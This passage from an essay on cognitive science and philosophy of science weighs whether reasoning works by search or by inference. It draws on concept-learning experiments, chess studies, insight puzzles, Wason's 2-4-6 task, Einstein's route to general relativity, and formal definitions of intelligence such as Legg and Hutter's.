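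In other experiments, people were less systematic. In *Hypothesis Sampling and Information Processing in Concept Identification*, DePalma (1971) gave 96 undergraduates sixteen problems each and asked them, "How did you make that choice?" The students sometimes changed their hypothesis after being right, returned to hypotheses they had already rejected, and chose new ones that conflicted with what they had just learned. Letting them use pencil and paper made no significant difference, which counts against the idea that memory was their main problem.

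DePalma also objects that blank trials reveal only one hypothesis at a time, even though Levine believed that people held several. Kornreich had earlier avoided this problem by giving people eight buttons, one for each hypothesis, and asking them to indicate every hypothesis that could still be right. They did about as well as people who had blank trials.

In *Some Hypothesis Theory Models for Performance in Concept Learning Tasks*, Kenoyer (1970) tried to combine elimination and forgetting in a single model. In the model, each round of feedback has some chance of eliminating each wrong hypothesis, and each eliminated hypothesis has some chance of coming back. The best version accounted for 97% of the variation in the average learning curves but failed a strict statistical test.

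Levine's results count strongly against the idea that people test one hypothesis after another, but they don't show whether people narrowed the set by search or by inference. People could check each remaining hypothesis against the new pattern, which would be search in the narrow sense. They could also remember what the correct patterns have had in common, say "large, black and on the left", and drop whatever the next correct pattern lacks. In Levine's task, a list of shared features is also a list of the remaining hypotheses, so both methods lead to the same choices. Bruner's cards are better for telling the methods apart, because with them a list of four attributes can stand for sixteen rules.

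These tasks also involve very few hypotheses. Schlag-Rey and Suppes raise this objection to blank trials in *Higher Order Dimensions in Concept Identification*. In their own, more complex task, people seemed to choose from organised groups of hypotheses instead of from the whole set. Garavan, Doherty and Mynatt asked twenty science students to discover the laws of motion in a simulated universe, without giving them a list of hypotheses. Students told to come up with several hypotheses and try to refute them did significantly worse than the others. The sample was small and the instructions combined two pieces of advice, but the result suggests that comparing many hypotheses may not help when people have to invent them.

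### How much do chess players search?

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players to think aloud while they chose a move, and published the results in 1946 in a book that appeared in English as *Thought and Choice in Chess*. In his best-known position, five grandmasters considered an average of about 35 moves each, counting replies and later moves, and five weaker experts considered about 31. The longest lines in both groups were about seven half-moves deep (a half-move is one player's turn), but the grandmasters chose better moves.

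These figures suggest that grandmasters know better where to look. But ten players and one position are weak evidence that strong players never search more. Neil Charness (1981) tested 34 players over a wider range of ability and found that they looked about 1.5 half-moves further ahead for every 200 points of rating. In *Adaptive Expert Decision Making* (2004), Guillermo Campitelli and Fernand Gobet used harder positions, gave players more time, and found that skilled players searched more and deeper.

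Bas van Opheusden and colleagues (2023) came to a similar conclusion in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*. They fitted a computer model to people's moves in a simpler game, in which players try to get four pieces in a row, and estimated that better players planned further ahead. The model also predicted how long people took and where they looked. This is good evidence for search, although the estimates of depth come from a model that assumes people search.

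Still, a few dozen moves is far fewer than a chess program examines, so much of players' skill must come from something else, possibly recognition. William Chase and Simon (1973) showed players a position from a game for five seconds. A master could put back about sixteen pieces correctly, a good club player about eight and a beginner about four. When the pieces stood on random squares, the master's advantage almost disappeared.

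Dennis Holding and Robert Reynolds (1982) tested 24 chess players on partly random positions and found that the stronger players remembered the positions no better than the weaker ones but still chose better moves. Familiar patterns can't fully explain this advantage, though stronger players may also be better at judging the positions they reach.

Bruce Burns (2004) looked at fast chess, where players have less than 5% of the usual time and so can search much less. Results in fast games accounted for up to 81% of the variation in players' ratings. This suggests most of the difference between players comes from quick processes such as recognition. Search could still contribute more than the remaining 19%, since players who recognise good moves quickly are probably also better at searching when they have time.

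Recognition can even stop a search. Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Gobet (2008) gave strong players a position with a familiar way to win and a quicker but less familiar one. Players who had noticed the familiar win said they were looking for something better, but their eyes kept returning to the squares involved in the familiar win. The study also shows a limit of de Groot's method, because people's reports of what they are considering can be wrong.

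The chess evidence favours Newell and Simon's view that knowledge guides search. Someone who thinks inference replaces search could accept the same evidence and say that players try out moves only when they have no more constraints to apply. But recognition fits neither description well, because a player who sees the right move immediately hasn't compared it with others or derived it.

### Bread and butter

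Craig Kaplan and Simon studied how people solve the puzzle of the checkerboard with two corners missing, where the trick is to count the squares of each colour. Their paper *In Search of Insight* (1990) describes a graduate student in chemical engineering who worked on it for eighteen hours and filled 61 pages of a notebook without solving it.

Kaplan and Simon gave people four versions of the checkerboard puzzle. The squares were blank, coloured in the usual way, or labelled with alternating words, either "black" and "pink" or "bread" and "butter". People with the bread-and-butter board solved the puzzle about twice as fast as people with the blank one, and needed fewer hints. Colours are normal on a checkerboard and easy to ignore, but the words "bread" and "butter" are unexpected, so people wonder why they are there.

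People also did better if they noticed what stayed the same each time they failed. For example, every failed attempt that leaves two squares uncovered leaves two of the same kind. Kaplan and Simon concluded that solvers search through ways of representing the problem, and that looking for what never changes is a good heuristic for that search.

This gives some support to Newell and Simon's suggestion that insight moves the search from solutions to representations. People tried dominoes first and looked for other approaches after that failed. But inference could explain the solution times just as well, since the printed words make a constraint easier to notice and the rest follows from it. The records of what people said and tried are more useful, because we can use them to check whether somebody considered several representations or only one.

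### Giving up a constraint

Stellan Ohlsson, another psychologist, proposed a different account of insight, in which people get stuck because they have imposed a constraint that isn't part of the problem, and have to relax it to find the solution. He, Günther Knoblich and two colleagues tested this idea in 1999 with false equations in Roman numerals made of matchsticks. People had to make each equation true by moving one stick.

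- VI = VII + I becomes true if a stick moves from the VII to the VI, giving VII = VI + I.
- III = III + III becomes true if the upright stick of the plus sign moves to make an equals sign, giving III = III = III.

The second is much harder, as Knoblich and colleagues had predicted. In ordinary arithmetic, people change numbers but leave the signs alone, and an equation normally has only one equals sign. The instructions don't impose either restriction.

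Carlo Reverberi and colleagues (2005) found support for this explanation in people with damage to the lateral frontal cortex, which may help restrict the responses a person considers. Of these patients, 82% solved the hardest kind of matchstick problem, compared with 43% of healthy people. If solving it depended mainly on searching well, we would not expect the damage to help.

Relaxing a constraint makes the hypothesis space larger, so it isn't narrowing. This is a problem for the view that good reasoning consists of adding constraints, because the solvers had too many. Relaxing a constraint still counts as inference in Harman's sense, which includes giving up beliefs, and Newell and Simon could call it a move from one problem space to another. Both descriptions are consistent with the patients' results, but neither predicts them without Ohlsson's extra claim about mistaken constraints.

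Removing the constraint is also not always enough. In the nine-dot problem, people have to join a three-by-three square of dots with four straight lines without lifting the pen, which is possible only if the lines go outside the square. Robert Weisberg and Joseph Alba (1981) told people that they could go outside it, and most still failed. They now had more lines to choose from, but they had to find the right ones.

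Janet Metcalfe and David Wiebe (1987) had people rate every fifteen seconds how close they thought they were to solving a problem. On algebra problems, the ratings rose gradually as people worked towards the answer. On insight problems, they stayed low until shortly before the end. The gradual rise fits the algebra example in Newell and Simon's lecture, where the solver compares each line with the form she wants. The low ratings on insight problems suggest that people had no such measure of progress, though they could still have been trying one approach after another.

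### Looking for counterexamples

One leading theory describes part of logical deduction as search, even though deduction looks like the clearest case of inference. According to Philip Johnson-Laird's theory of *mental models*, people imagine a situation in which the premises are true, draw a conclusion from it, and then look for another situation in which the premises are true but the conclusion is false. If they can't find one, they accept the conclusion.

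Suppose that all the artists in a room are beekeepers and that some of the beekeepers are chemists. Does it follow that some of the artists are chemists? Someone might imagine a few artists who keep bees, make one of them a chemist, and answer yes. If she then imagines that the only chemists are beekeepers who aren't artists, she will see that the answer is no.

People can find such counterexamples when asked. Monica Bucciarelli and Johnson-Laird (1999) gave participants cut-out shapes to represent the people in the premises, and found that they could often build a situation that refuted a conclusion. Whether people do this without being asked is less clear. If the theory is right, they should consider more alternatives when a problem allows several situations than when it allows only one. Stephen Newstead, Simon Handley and Hannah Buck (1999) ran several experiments and found little evidence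 of this.

Jonathan Evans and colleagues, including Johnson-Laird, found in 1999 that people accept some invalid conclusions about as often as valid ones. These invalid conclusions hold in the first situation most people would imagine but fail in others, which suggests that people often stop at the first one. Thad Polk and Newell (1995) could explain people's answers by supposing that they repeatedly reread and re-encode the premises without searching for counterexamples.

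On the whole, this evidence counts against the idea that people routinely search when they make deductions. It doesn't show that they use logical rules instead, since someone who accepts whatever is true in the first situation she imagines isn't following a valid rule. Deduction could still count as search in the wide sense, since a person who imagines one situation and stops has done a poor search of that kind.

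### Learning rules from a few examples

In *Symbolic metaprogram search improves learning efficiency and explains rule learning in humans*, Joshua Rule and colleagues (2024) compared people directly with programs that search. People saw lists of numbers before and after an unknown rule changed them, and tried to predict what the rule would do to the next list. For example, if [3, 8, 5] became [5, 8, 3], the rule might be to reverse the list. The study used 100 rules, some of which required several operations.

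A program can learn such a rule by generating short programs and testing them on the examples. This works for simple rules, but the number of possible programs grows so fast with their length that finding long ones this way is impractical. Rule and colleagues built a learner that searches through *metaprograms*, programs that revise other programs. The learner can start with a program that merely repeats the examples, then find what the examples have in common and replace the part that differs with a variable. A short series of such revisions can produce a long program.

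This learner matched people's performance better than the alternatives that Rule and colleagues tested, and it needed orders of magnitude less search. Using conservative assumptions about how fast people think, they estimate that the computation the learner needed to do as well as the median person would fit into the time people spend thinking.

Here the number of candidates was measured, at least for the programs, and the result favours the view that people search very little compared with a program that generates and tests rules directly. But the successful learner is still a search program by any definition, since it generates and evaluates metaprograms. The other side would count many of its steps as inference, such as working out what the examples share. People may also not take the same steps as the program, even though their results match, because a different process could succeed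 and fail on the same rules.

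## Where the hypotheses come from

Levine's students chose among eight features, and sudoku players choose among nine digits. In both cases, somebody had already drawn up a hypothesis space that contained the answer. Narrowing only removes possibilities, so it can't lead a reasoner to an answer that the space leaves out.

Suppose Mitchell's bird eats any berry that is red or large. None of the 28 rules matches this, because each rule joins its requirements with "and". The bird eats a berry that is red, small and smooth, and refuses one that is blue, small and smooth. The program now has four rules left, which all require a red berry and are all wrong. If the bird then eats a large, smooth, blue berry, the program has no rules left, which shows that the space was too small. But if nobody offers a large blue berry, the program may narrow the four rules to "red" and stop there.

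Testing the 28 rules one at a time would lead to the same mistake, so this weakness doesn't favour either view of narrowing. The two views differ on how someone comes to think of "red or large".

### Ruling out every rival but one

*Eliminative induction* means accepting a hypothesis because the evidence has ruled out its rivals. The philosopher John Norton describes the argument as having two kinds of premise. The first kind states that the truth lies within a given range of hypotheses, and the second rules out members of that range. Much of the risk lies in the first kind, because if the range leaves out the truth, even careful elimination leads to a false conclusion.

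*Eliminative Induction as a Method of Discovery* (Norton, 1995) treats elimination as a way of finding theories as well as testing them. It applies the method to Einstein, who had to find his way through a "chaos of possibilities". On this account, the theory can come at the end of the elimination, as 1001 does in substitution, so nobody has to propose it at the start.

John Earman's version, in his 1992 book *Bayes or Bust?*, is more concerned with testing. Earman thinks scientists can make progress by ruling out large parts of the space, even if they don't get down to a single theory. They also don't need to list the theories in the space. *Induction and Confirmation*, Norton's summary of his case studies, gives the example of Henri Poincaré and Paul Ehrenfest, who argued in the 1910s that the measured spectrum of heat radiation requires energy to come in separate amounts. Their argument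 counted against every theory in which energy varies continuously, including theories nobody had written down.

Alexander Bird applies the same idea to explanations. Many philosophers hold that we infer the best available explanation, and Peter Lipton judged explanations partly by their "loveliness", meaning how much understanding they would give if true. In *Inference to the Only Explanation* (2007), Bird proposes a stricter pattern. If a fact has an explanation, that explanation is on a list of candidates, and all but one of the candidates are false, then the remaining one is correct. In *Eliminative Abduction*, Bird calls this "Holmesian inference", after Sherlock Holmes, and argues that Ignaz Semmelweis's work on childbed fever fits it better than it fits Lipton's account.

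Semmelweis worked in a Vienna hospital with two maternity wards. In 1846, about 11% of the mothers in the first ward died of childbed fever, but fewer than 3% in the second. He ruled out overcrowding, because the second ward was more crowded, and bad air, because both wards had the same air. He changed the position in which women gave birth and had the priest take a different route to the dying, but neither made any difference.

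By early 1847 Semmelweis had rejected the explanations he could think of. Then a colleague cut his finger during an autopsy and died of what looked like the same disease. Semmelweis concluded that doctors and students were carrying something from the corpses to the first ward, and made them wash their hands in chlorinated lime. In 1848 the death rate there was about 1.3%.

Semmelweis did well to rule out hypotheses, but this didn't give him the answer. His colleague's death led him to a hypothesis that hadn't been on his list, that doctors were carrying matter from corpses to their patients. Nobody on the ward was considering bacteria, and the new hypothesis was still too narrow, because Semmelweis later found that doctors could also carry the disease from living patients.

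### Two, four, six

In 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason gave 29 students a small version of this problem. He told them that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule he had in mind. To discover the rule, they proposed other sets of three numbers, and he told them whether each one fitted. They could announce the rule when they felt sure of it.

In Wason's experiment, students had to work out a rule that was simply any three numbers in increasing order. A typical student thought of "numbers that go up by two" and tried 8, 10, 12, then 20, 22, 24, then 1, 3, 5. All of them fit Wason's rule, so she announced her own, which was wrong. Of the 29 students, only six got the rule right without announcing a wrong one first, while 13 announced one wrong rule, nine announced two or more, and one never announced any.

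The student's tests could have refuted some rules, such as "even numbers". But every set that goes up by two is also in increasing order, so no test of this kind could distinguish her rule from Wason's. She needed to try a set that broke her own rule, such as 3, 7, 50.

People often cite the experiment as evidence that we look for confirmation instead of trying to prove ourselves wrong. Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha argued in 1987 that testing cases you expect to fit is usually sensible, but fails here because the true rule is much broader than the one people think of. If the rule had been narrower than the student's, some of her tests would have failed and shown her that her guess was wrong.

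Every student understood "in increasing order", so the rule was in their latent hypothesis space, the set of hypotheses they could represent. For many, it was missing from the explicit space, the set they were considering. Both views can explain this, since the students may have generated too few candidates or failed to ask what else 2, 4, 6 and 8, 10, 12 had in common. Ryan Tweney and colleagues found in 1980 that a change of wording helped a lot. They told people that there were two rules, called DAX and MED, and that every set of numbers fitted one or the other. About 60% then got the rule right at the first attempt. "MED" was just a new name for the sets that didn't fit the original rule, but it gave people a reason to explore them.

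### Theories nobody has thought of

Kyle Stanford thinks scientists are regularly in the position of Wason's students. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), he argues that scientists have repeatedly accepted a theory after ruling out every rival they knew of, and that later scientists preferred one nobody had thought of at the time. The earlier evidence often supported the later theory just as well. Stanford concludes that today's fundamental theories probably have unconceived rivals too.

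One of Stanford's examples is Charles Darwin's theory of heredity. Darwin suggested in 1868 that all parts of the body shed tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and pass to the offspring. Francis Galton later proposed that parents and children are alike because both grow from hereditary material that passes down the family line. According to Stanford, Darwin never thought of this second kind of explanation, rather than considering it and rejecting it.

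One reply is that failing to find a rival to a theory is evidence that there is none. Scientists sometimes have little else to go on. An essay published by Oxford University Press (2014) mentions palaeontology and archaeology, which try to describe events that left few traces. Richard Dawid, Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger showed in *The No Alternatives Argument* (2015) that the reasoning can be valid, but how much it proves depends on how good scientists are at finding rivals. Suppose a theory has a 50% chance of having no serious rival. If scientists would find an existing rival 70% of the time, their failure to find one raises that chance to 77%. If they would find it only 10% of the time, the chance rises to 53%. Stanford's history is evidence that the 10% figure may be more realistic.

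A better reply is that scientists can rule out theories they haven't thought of. Earman's main example is gravity. In a *metric theory*, matter and light respond to gravity only through the geometry of space and time. Physicists can describe how any such theory behaves in weak gravity, as in the solar system, using about ten numbers. One of them, called gamma, measures how much a mass curves space. In general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, gamma is 1. If gamma were 0, the Sun would bend starlight half as much as Einstein predicted in 1915.

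In 2003, physicists used radio signals to the Cassini spacecraft to measure gamma and reported that it lies within a few hundred-thousandths of 1. This result counts against every metric theory that gives gamma a clearly different value, including theories nobody has thought of, much as the colouring argument rules out every arrangement of dominoes.

This answers Stanford only where scientists can divide up the space without knowing its members. The true theory might not be a metric theory, and some metric theories give values too close to 1 for any instrument to detect the difference. Still, the physicists didn't get this result by listing rival theories and testing them in turn, so people who think inference can replace search have a good case here.

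### Twenty-seven bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, argues that reasoners must do most of this elimination before they name a theory. His essay *Einstein's Arrogance* starts from Einstein's reply to a journalist who asked what he would do if the eclipse observations of 1919 contradicted general relativity. Einstein said that he would feel sorry for the good Lord, because the theory was correct.

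Suppose the right theory is one of 100 million, all equally likely at first. Each bit of evidence for a theory doubles its odds, so 27 bits multiply them by 2^27, or about 134 million, which raises the right theory's probability to about 57%. Twenty bits are not enough, because they correspond to a test that a wrong theory passes about once in a million times, which would still leave about a hundred wrong theories.

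Yudkowsky points out that people need evidence to pick out the right theory for attention, before they reach the stage of justifying it, which is where scientists usually think of evidence as necessary. He says the same is true of hunches, because the brain can't select the right one without information. When Einstein first wrote down the correct equations, he must therefore have had enough evidence to locate them. It would be a strange coincidence if he had exactly enough and none to spare, so he was probably entitled to be confident.

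I think the argument is right about the amount of evidence but draws its conclusion about Einstein too quickly. A physicist can propose a theory without enough evidence to single it out. Cutting 100 million theories to a shortlist of 100 takes about 20 bits, and choosing from the shortlist takes another 7. If a hundred physicists each champion a different theory from the list, one of them will be right, although she should have given her theory a probability of only 1%. People will remember her and forget the other ninety-nine. In a later essay, *Einstein's Speed*, Yudkowsky warns about this bias himself, but he doubts that luck could explain someone who succeeded several times.

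Even with this correction, producing the shortlist takes about three-quarters of the bits. That is a good argument against the view that science consists of guessing freely and then testing the guesses. But it doesn't show whether the person who produced the shortlist used search or inference, because the argument is only about how much information she needed.

### How Einstein found general relativity

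*Einstein's Speed* describes how Einstein might have narrowed the space. He believed that nobody in a closed room should be able to tell whether the room was accelerating or the rest of the universe was accelerating the other way. He knew that all bodies fall at the same rate, which suggested that they follow the straightest available paths through a curved space and time. The new theory also had to fit special relativity (his 1905 theory of space and time) and conserve energy and momentum. According to Yudkowsky, Einstein learned from existing laws what a physical law should look like and used this to predict the next one. Yudkowsky added that Einstein did this without making a mistake that experimental evidence had to correct, and used Mercury's orbit only to check the result.

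The computer scientist Scott Aaronson corrected the last part in the comments. From 1913 to 1915, Einstein gave up *general covariance*, the requirement that the laws take the same form in all coordinate systems. He believed he had shown that no acceptable theory of gravity could satisfy it. Aaronson wrote that one of the main reasons Einstein returned to general covariance was that his equations gave a figure for Mercury that was too small by a factor of two. Yudkowsky accepted the correction.

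*Einstein's Conflicting Heuristics* (Norton, 2020) describes a history with more wrong turns. It begins with the *principle of equivalence*, which Einstein adopted in 1907 and which treats uniform acceleration as physically equivalent to a uniform gravitational field. By 1912 the principle had led him to a theory of unchanging gravitational fields, which turned out to violate the conservation of momentum. He changed the theory, and the principle then held only for infinitely small fields. In 1913 he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann used the conservation of energy and momentum to derive equations for a more general theory, in which the original principle failed completely.

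Einstein kept the conservation requirement until the end. It came with a procedure that picked out particular equations, so this part of his work was much closer to inference than to trying out formulas. But Norton argues that the famous principles could never have produced the theory by themselves, and that some of them were mistaken. For instance, Einstein had hoped that the other masses in the universe would completely determine a body's inertia. General relativity doesn't work that way, and he eventually dropped the idea.

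Unlike a constraint solver's constraints, which define the problem, Einstein's were partly guesses, and a wrong one could rule out the truth. This seems to have happened. Norton, in *Einstein's Methods*, describes a private notebook in which Einstein tried a physical approach and a mathematical one and could not make them agree. In it, Einstein considered equations close to the final ones and rejected them. Norton (2000), in *Nature is the Realisation of the Simplest Conceivable Mathematical Ideas*, adds that Einstein came to believe his neglect of mathematical simplicity had delayed him by three years and nearly lost him priority.

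Einstein published at least six sets of equations: two in 1912, for unchanging fields only, one in 1913, and three in November 1915. On the narrow definition, this was a small search over eight years. Einstein derived his candidates from constraints, and when he found something wrong, he went back to change a constraint. This resembles a solver that mostly propagates but sometimes has to backtrack, except that a solver doesn't change its constraints.

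### Having the evidence and finding the answer

Einstein's detour also shows why information and computation need separate accounts. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit turns slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. Between 1913 and 1915, Einstein gained almost no new evidence about gravity. The evidence favouring his final equations was already available, but he had not yet worked out what followed from it.

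The parity clues with errors in them are a cleaner case. Enough of them determine the answer, but nobody knows an efficient way to find it. In other cases the information is missing and more computation can't replace it, just as no amount of thought will reveal how a fair coin landed in another room.

So Yudkowsky's 27 bits measure the minimum information needed, not the effort. A reasoner could use them to test 100 million theories one by one or to derive the right one in a few steps.

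The argument therefore doesn't favor either camp, because the number of bits would be the same on both accounts. Supporters of search can say that Einstein's brain used the evidence to sort unconsciously through an enormous number of possibilities, while supporters of inference can say that he derived features the theory must have.

### Why phones must be off on a plane

In a debate recorded by MIT OpenCourseWare, the cognitive scientist Tomer Ullman defended the view that children learn theories by a kind of random search, and the psychologist Laura Schulz argued that this can't fully explain how they learn.

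In Ullman's example, a child plays with blocks that look alike, although some are magnets, some are metal and some are plastic. Remembering which pairs stick together would help her little in predicting what a new block will do. A good theory has two hidden kinds of block and a few rules: magnets stick to magnets, magnets stick to metal, and sticking works in both directions.

Ullman's model has a grammar that can generate endlessly many theories of this sort. The model holds one theory at a time. At each step it makes a random change, such as adding or deleting a rule, and scores the old and new theories by how simple they are and how well they fit the data. It moves to the new theory if that one scores better, and sometimes if it scores a little worse, which helps it get past theories that no single change would improve. Ullman thinks the model's false starts and sudden improvements resemble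 those of children.

Schulz replied with a story about her daughter, who was about three and a half when she heard that plane passengers must turn off their phones. The girl said this was because it's too noisy to hear when the plane takes off. She was wrong, but her answer, if true, would have explained the rule. She didn't suggest that planes and phones are both made of metal, or that planes are big and phones are small. A program that makes random changes produces many ideas like those last two, which aren't the right kind of answer.

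Schulz thinks people avoid this because they know something about the solution before they have it. For example, they know that the answer to a "who" question will be a person and the answer to a "where" question will be a place. She calls her alternative *goal-constrained hypothesis generation*.

She described experiments in which children saw a machine that could make a ball glide up and down a screen or jump from bottom to top. Some of the machine's parts moved smoothly and others moved in jumps. The experimenters hid the parts and asked which one had moved the ball. The children tended to choose a smoothly moving part when the ball glided and a jumping part when it jumped, though they had never seen any part cause anything. In an experiment by Pedro Tsividis, children matched flickering or steadily changing lights to bugs that changed in similar ways.

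These results show that children use the form of a problem to judge answers. They are weaker evidence about how children come up with answers, because the experimenters supplied the options, as Schulz acknowledged.

Ullman agreed that purely random search would not work, and offered several improvements:

- **Speed.** Steve Piantadosi has run such searches on graphics processors, at something like a million proposals a second. Perhaps the girl's brain also rejected a great many ideas before she became aware of one.
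- **Better changes.** Owen Lewis's program uses each surprising example to decide which part of the current theory to change.
- **Reusable parts.** Eyal Dechter's program designs electronic circuits, saves combinations that have worked, and treats each as a single part from then on.
- **Spaces made to order.** To name a romantic film, a program can collect the titles of existing ones and recombine their words. Ullman's simple version came up with "Land of Roses", but also "Legend of Legend".

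Schulz liked these ideas but thought that most of them still used the data, rather than the question, to generate hypotheses. Although existing titles help someone name a new film, knowing about other sweets doesn't help much to explain how peppermints get their stripes. People who have never thought about it can still suggest a swinging pendulum that drips colour, because they see that stripes need something that repeats.

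The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Schulz said her proposal was a way to confine random search to a much smaller space. In Newell and Simon's terms, it would move part of the test into the generator. They would call that intelligent search, while their opponents would say the child infers what kind of answer is possible and has little left to search.

### Narrowing a space or building one

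Whether knowing the kind of answer narrows a space or builds one depends on which space we mean. The girl could already understand "too noisy to hear", so the idea was in her latent space before she heard the announcement. Relative to that space, the question narrowed what she might say. But she had no list of explanations in mind, so her explicit space began empty, and the question helped her build it.

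Dechter's circuits illustrate the same point. Suppose a program can choose from ten parts at each step, and the right design takes twelve steps. There are a trillion designs of that length. If the right design consists of four copies of a three-part block that the program has already saved, the block becomes an eleventh choice and the program needs only four steps. There are 14,641 designs of that length. The program can build exactly the same circuits as before, so its latent space hasn't changed, but it now has a realistic chance of making the right design explicit.

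Ullman can therefore claim that there is always a larger space of possible theories, and that learning means reaching a good one within it. That is true of any learner whose possible theories we can describe, so it doesn't show that children generate and reject candidates. Schulz can claim that children make very few bad theories explicit, but they may still be searching if Piantadosi is right about unconscious proposals. Knowing how many proposals a child rejects would help settle the matter, but introspection is a poor guide to that number, and Schulz said the question was still open.

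Neither account fully explains how a latent space grows. In 1907 Einstein did not yet know the mathematics of curved spaces, and he needed Grossmann's help to learn it. General relativity was already in his latent space if that space included everything he could have learned to represent, but not if it included only what he could express with the concepts he had. Ullman's model starts with a grammar that already covers the answer. Schulz's constraints can specify what an answer must do, but they may not supply the concepts needed to state it.

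## How the definition of intelligence changes the answer

Suppose one child thinks of the right explanation at once, and another reaches it after unconsciously rejecting a thousand wrong ones. Whether one of them is more intelligent depends on whether intelligence means finding the right explanation, finding it with little effort, or finding it in a particular way.

We can compare these definitions numerically using a larger version of the four-bit puzzle, with 20 unknown bits and 20 parity (odd-or-even) clues. The clues are independent, meaning that none follows from the others, so each clue halves the number of possible strings. That number falls from 2^20 = 1,048,576 to one after the twentieth clue.

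Four solvers give the right string.

| Solver | What it does | Strings written out | Other steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enumerator | tests strings in order until one fits every clue | about 524,288 on average | none |
| Eliminator | adds clues together until each mentions only one bit | 1 | at most 380 additions |
| Answer table | looks up the clues and reads off a stored answer | 1 | one lookup |
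| Guesser | names a string without reading the clues, and is lucky | 1 | none |

For each of the 20 bits, the eliminator uses one clue to remove that bit from the other 19 clues, which takes at most 20 × 19 = 380 additions. The first three solvers would also solve the next puzzle of this kind, while the guesser almost certainly wouldn't. The answer table is useful for testing definitions, but it could not exist, because there are about 3 × 10^107 sets of 20 independent clues and only about 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

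### Counting only results

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) starts from ten psychologists' definitions and looks for what they have in common. Most of them describe someone who deals with an environment, succeeds at something, and copes with situations nobody could fully anticipate. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter conclude that intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula for it is:

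Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, which is never more than 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so an environment whose description is ten bits shorter counts 1,024 times as much. The sum covers every environment of this kind whose probabilities a computer could calculate. Nobody can work out the score exactly, because no program can find K for every environment.

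If our puzzle gives a reward of 1 for the right string and 0 for any other, the enumerator, the eliminator and the answer table can each expect a reward of 1, and the guesser about a millionth. Luck doesn't raise the score, because V is an expected reward. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a man who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. Players who answer "yes" get the note, so by the thirteenth a sensible player will have settled on "yes". She doesn't know that the man will shoot anyone who says "yes" to the thirteenth. A player not intelligent enough to see the pattern might say "no" and survive, but Legg and Hutter still call "yes" the more intelligent answer.

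Legg and Hutter's formula puts no limits on how the agent works inside. They treat abilities like reasoning and planning as causes of intelligence, and other causes might do just as well. Newell and Simon also wrote that computer scientists measure a system's intelligence by its ability to achieve stated ends despite difficulties, which fits their view that the amount of search does not measure intelligence.

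The highest possible score belongs to a theoretical agent called AIXI, which considers every environment it might be in and every way the future might go, then takes the action with the greatest expected reward. This seems like an exhaustive search, and no computer could carry it out. But an agent that chose the same actions by a shortcut would get the same score.

Trial and error does lower an agent's score if the agent has to do it by acting in its environment. Suppose an environment accepts one string per turn and gives a reward of 1/2 for the right string on the first turn, 1/4 on the second, and so on. An enumerator that tests strings internally and then answers gets 1/2, as the eliminator does. An enumerator that has to submit each string to test it has an expected score of only about a millionth. Legg and Hutter point out that trying a vast number of solutions may eventually work without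 much intelligence, and that an intelligent agent learns as quickly as the problem allows. Under their formula, an agent loses score by learning slowly from its environment but not by thinking slowly between turns.

The score also depends on how much weight each environment gets. Legg and Hutter describe an agent's hypotheses as a set that shrinks as observations come in, but many hypotheses may still fit the observations. The sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 fits the rule 2k, which gives 10 next. It also fits 2k^4 − 20k^3 + 70k^2 − 98k + 48, which gives 58. Legg and Hutter appeal to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits, and therefore give simple environments more weight. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and performance but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor.

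Some weighting is unavoidable because infinitely many environments can't all count equally. With Legg and Hutter's weights, a simple program that records which actions have led to reward scores higher than Deep Blue, which could only play chess. All four puzzle solvers would score very low for the same reason.

### Twenty bits

Yudkowsky's measure also depends on results, but it applies to a single outcome. *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) compares the outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved with all the outcomes that were possible:

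optimization power = log2(number of possible outcomes / number at least as good as the one achieved)

Only one of the 1,048,576 strings is right, so reaching it takes log2(1,048,576) = 20 bits of optimization power. The enumerator, the eliminator, the answer table and the guesser each get 20 bits for this puzzle. If all wrong answers are equally bad, a wrong guess gets zero bits, so over many puzzles the guesser averages about 0.00002 bits while the other three stay at 20.

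The number of bits depends on what the solver wants. If the solver prefers strings that satisfy more clues, one that breaks a single clue is worth 15.6 bits, because only 21 strings are at least as good. The number also depends on how likely each outcome would have been otherwise. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) reviews several measures that compare outcomes with a default, such as what we would expect if the agent did nothing. If the right string had a default probability of 1 in 1,000, reaching it would be worth only about 10 bits.

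Neither adjustment concerns the solver's method. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected by comparing two landscapes of equal size, one with a single hill and one with many. Finding the highest point seems harder in the second, but the measure is the same for both if the highest points are equally improbable. Yudkowsky replied that this was a question about effort, and that a problem can be hard for one kind of search and easy for another. Another reader complained that the measure leaves out the number of trials. A later comment distinguishes *power*, which people can observe without caring how a mind works, from *effort*, which depends on the mind's method.

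In these terms, the three reliable solvers have equal power but use very different amounts of effort. These 20 bits measure how good an outcome is, while the 27 bits in Yudkowsky's argument about Einstein measure how much evidence a reasoner needs.

### Dividing by the effort

Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", not as raw bits. According to *[SEQ RERUN] Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, a short summary of his next essay, this requires dividing optimization power by either the resources used or the earlier optimization that went into the system. Ray Kurzweil's definition, quoted in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (Yudkowsky, 2008), also concerns the best use of limited resources, including time.

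The answer table ranks first or last among the three reliable solvers, depending on what we divide by. If we divide by the steps it takes to answer, the table ranks first, with 20 bits for one lookup. The eliminator gets at least 0.05 bits per addition, and the enumerator about 0.00004 bits per test. If we divide by earlier work, the table does far worse than the others, because somebody had to fill in 3 × 10^107 answers. *Measuring Optimization Power* discusses a similar ambiguity with Deep Blue, which took its programmers a single effort but had to work out each game afresh.

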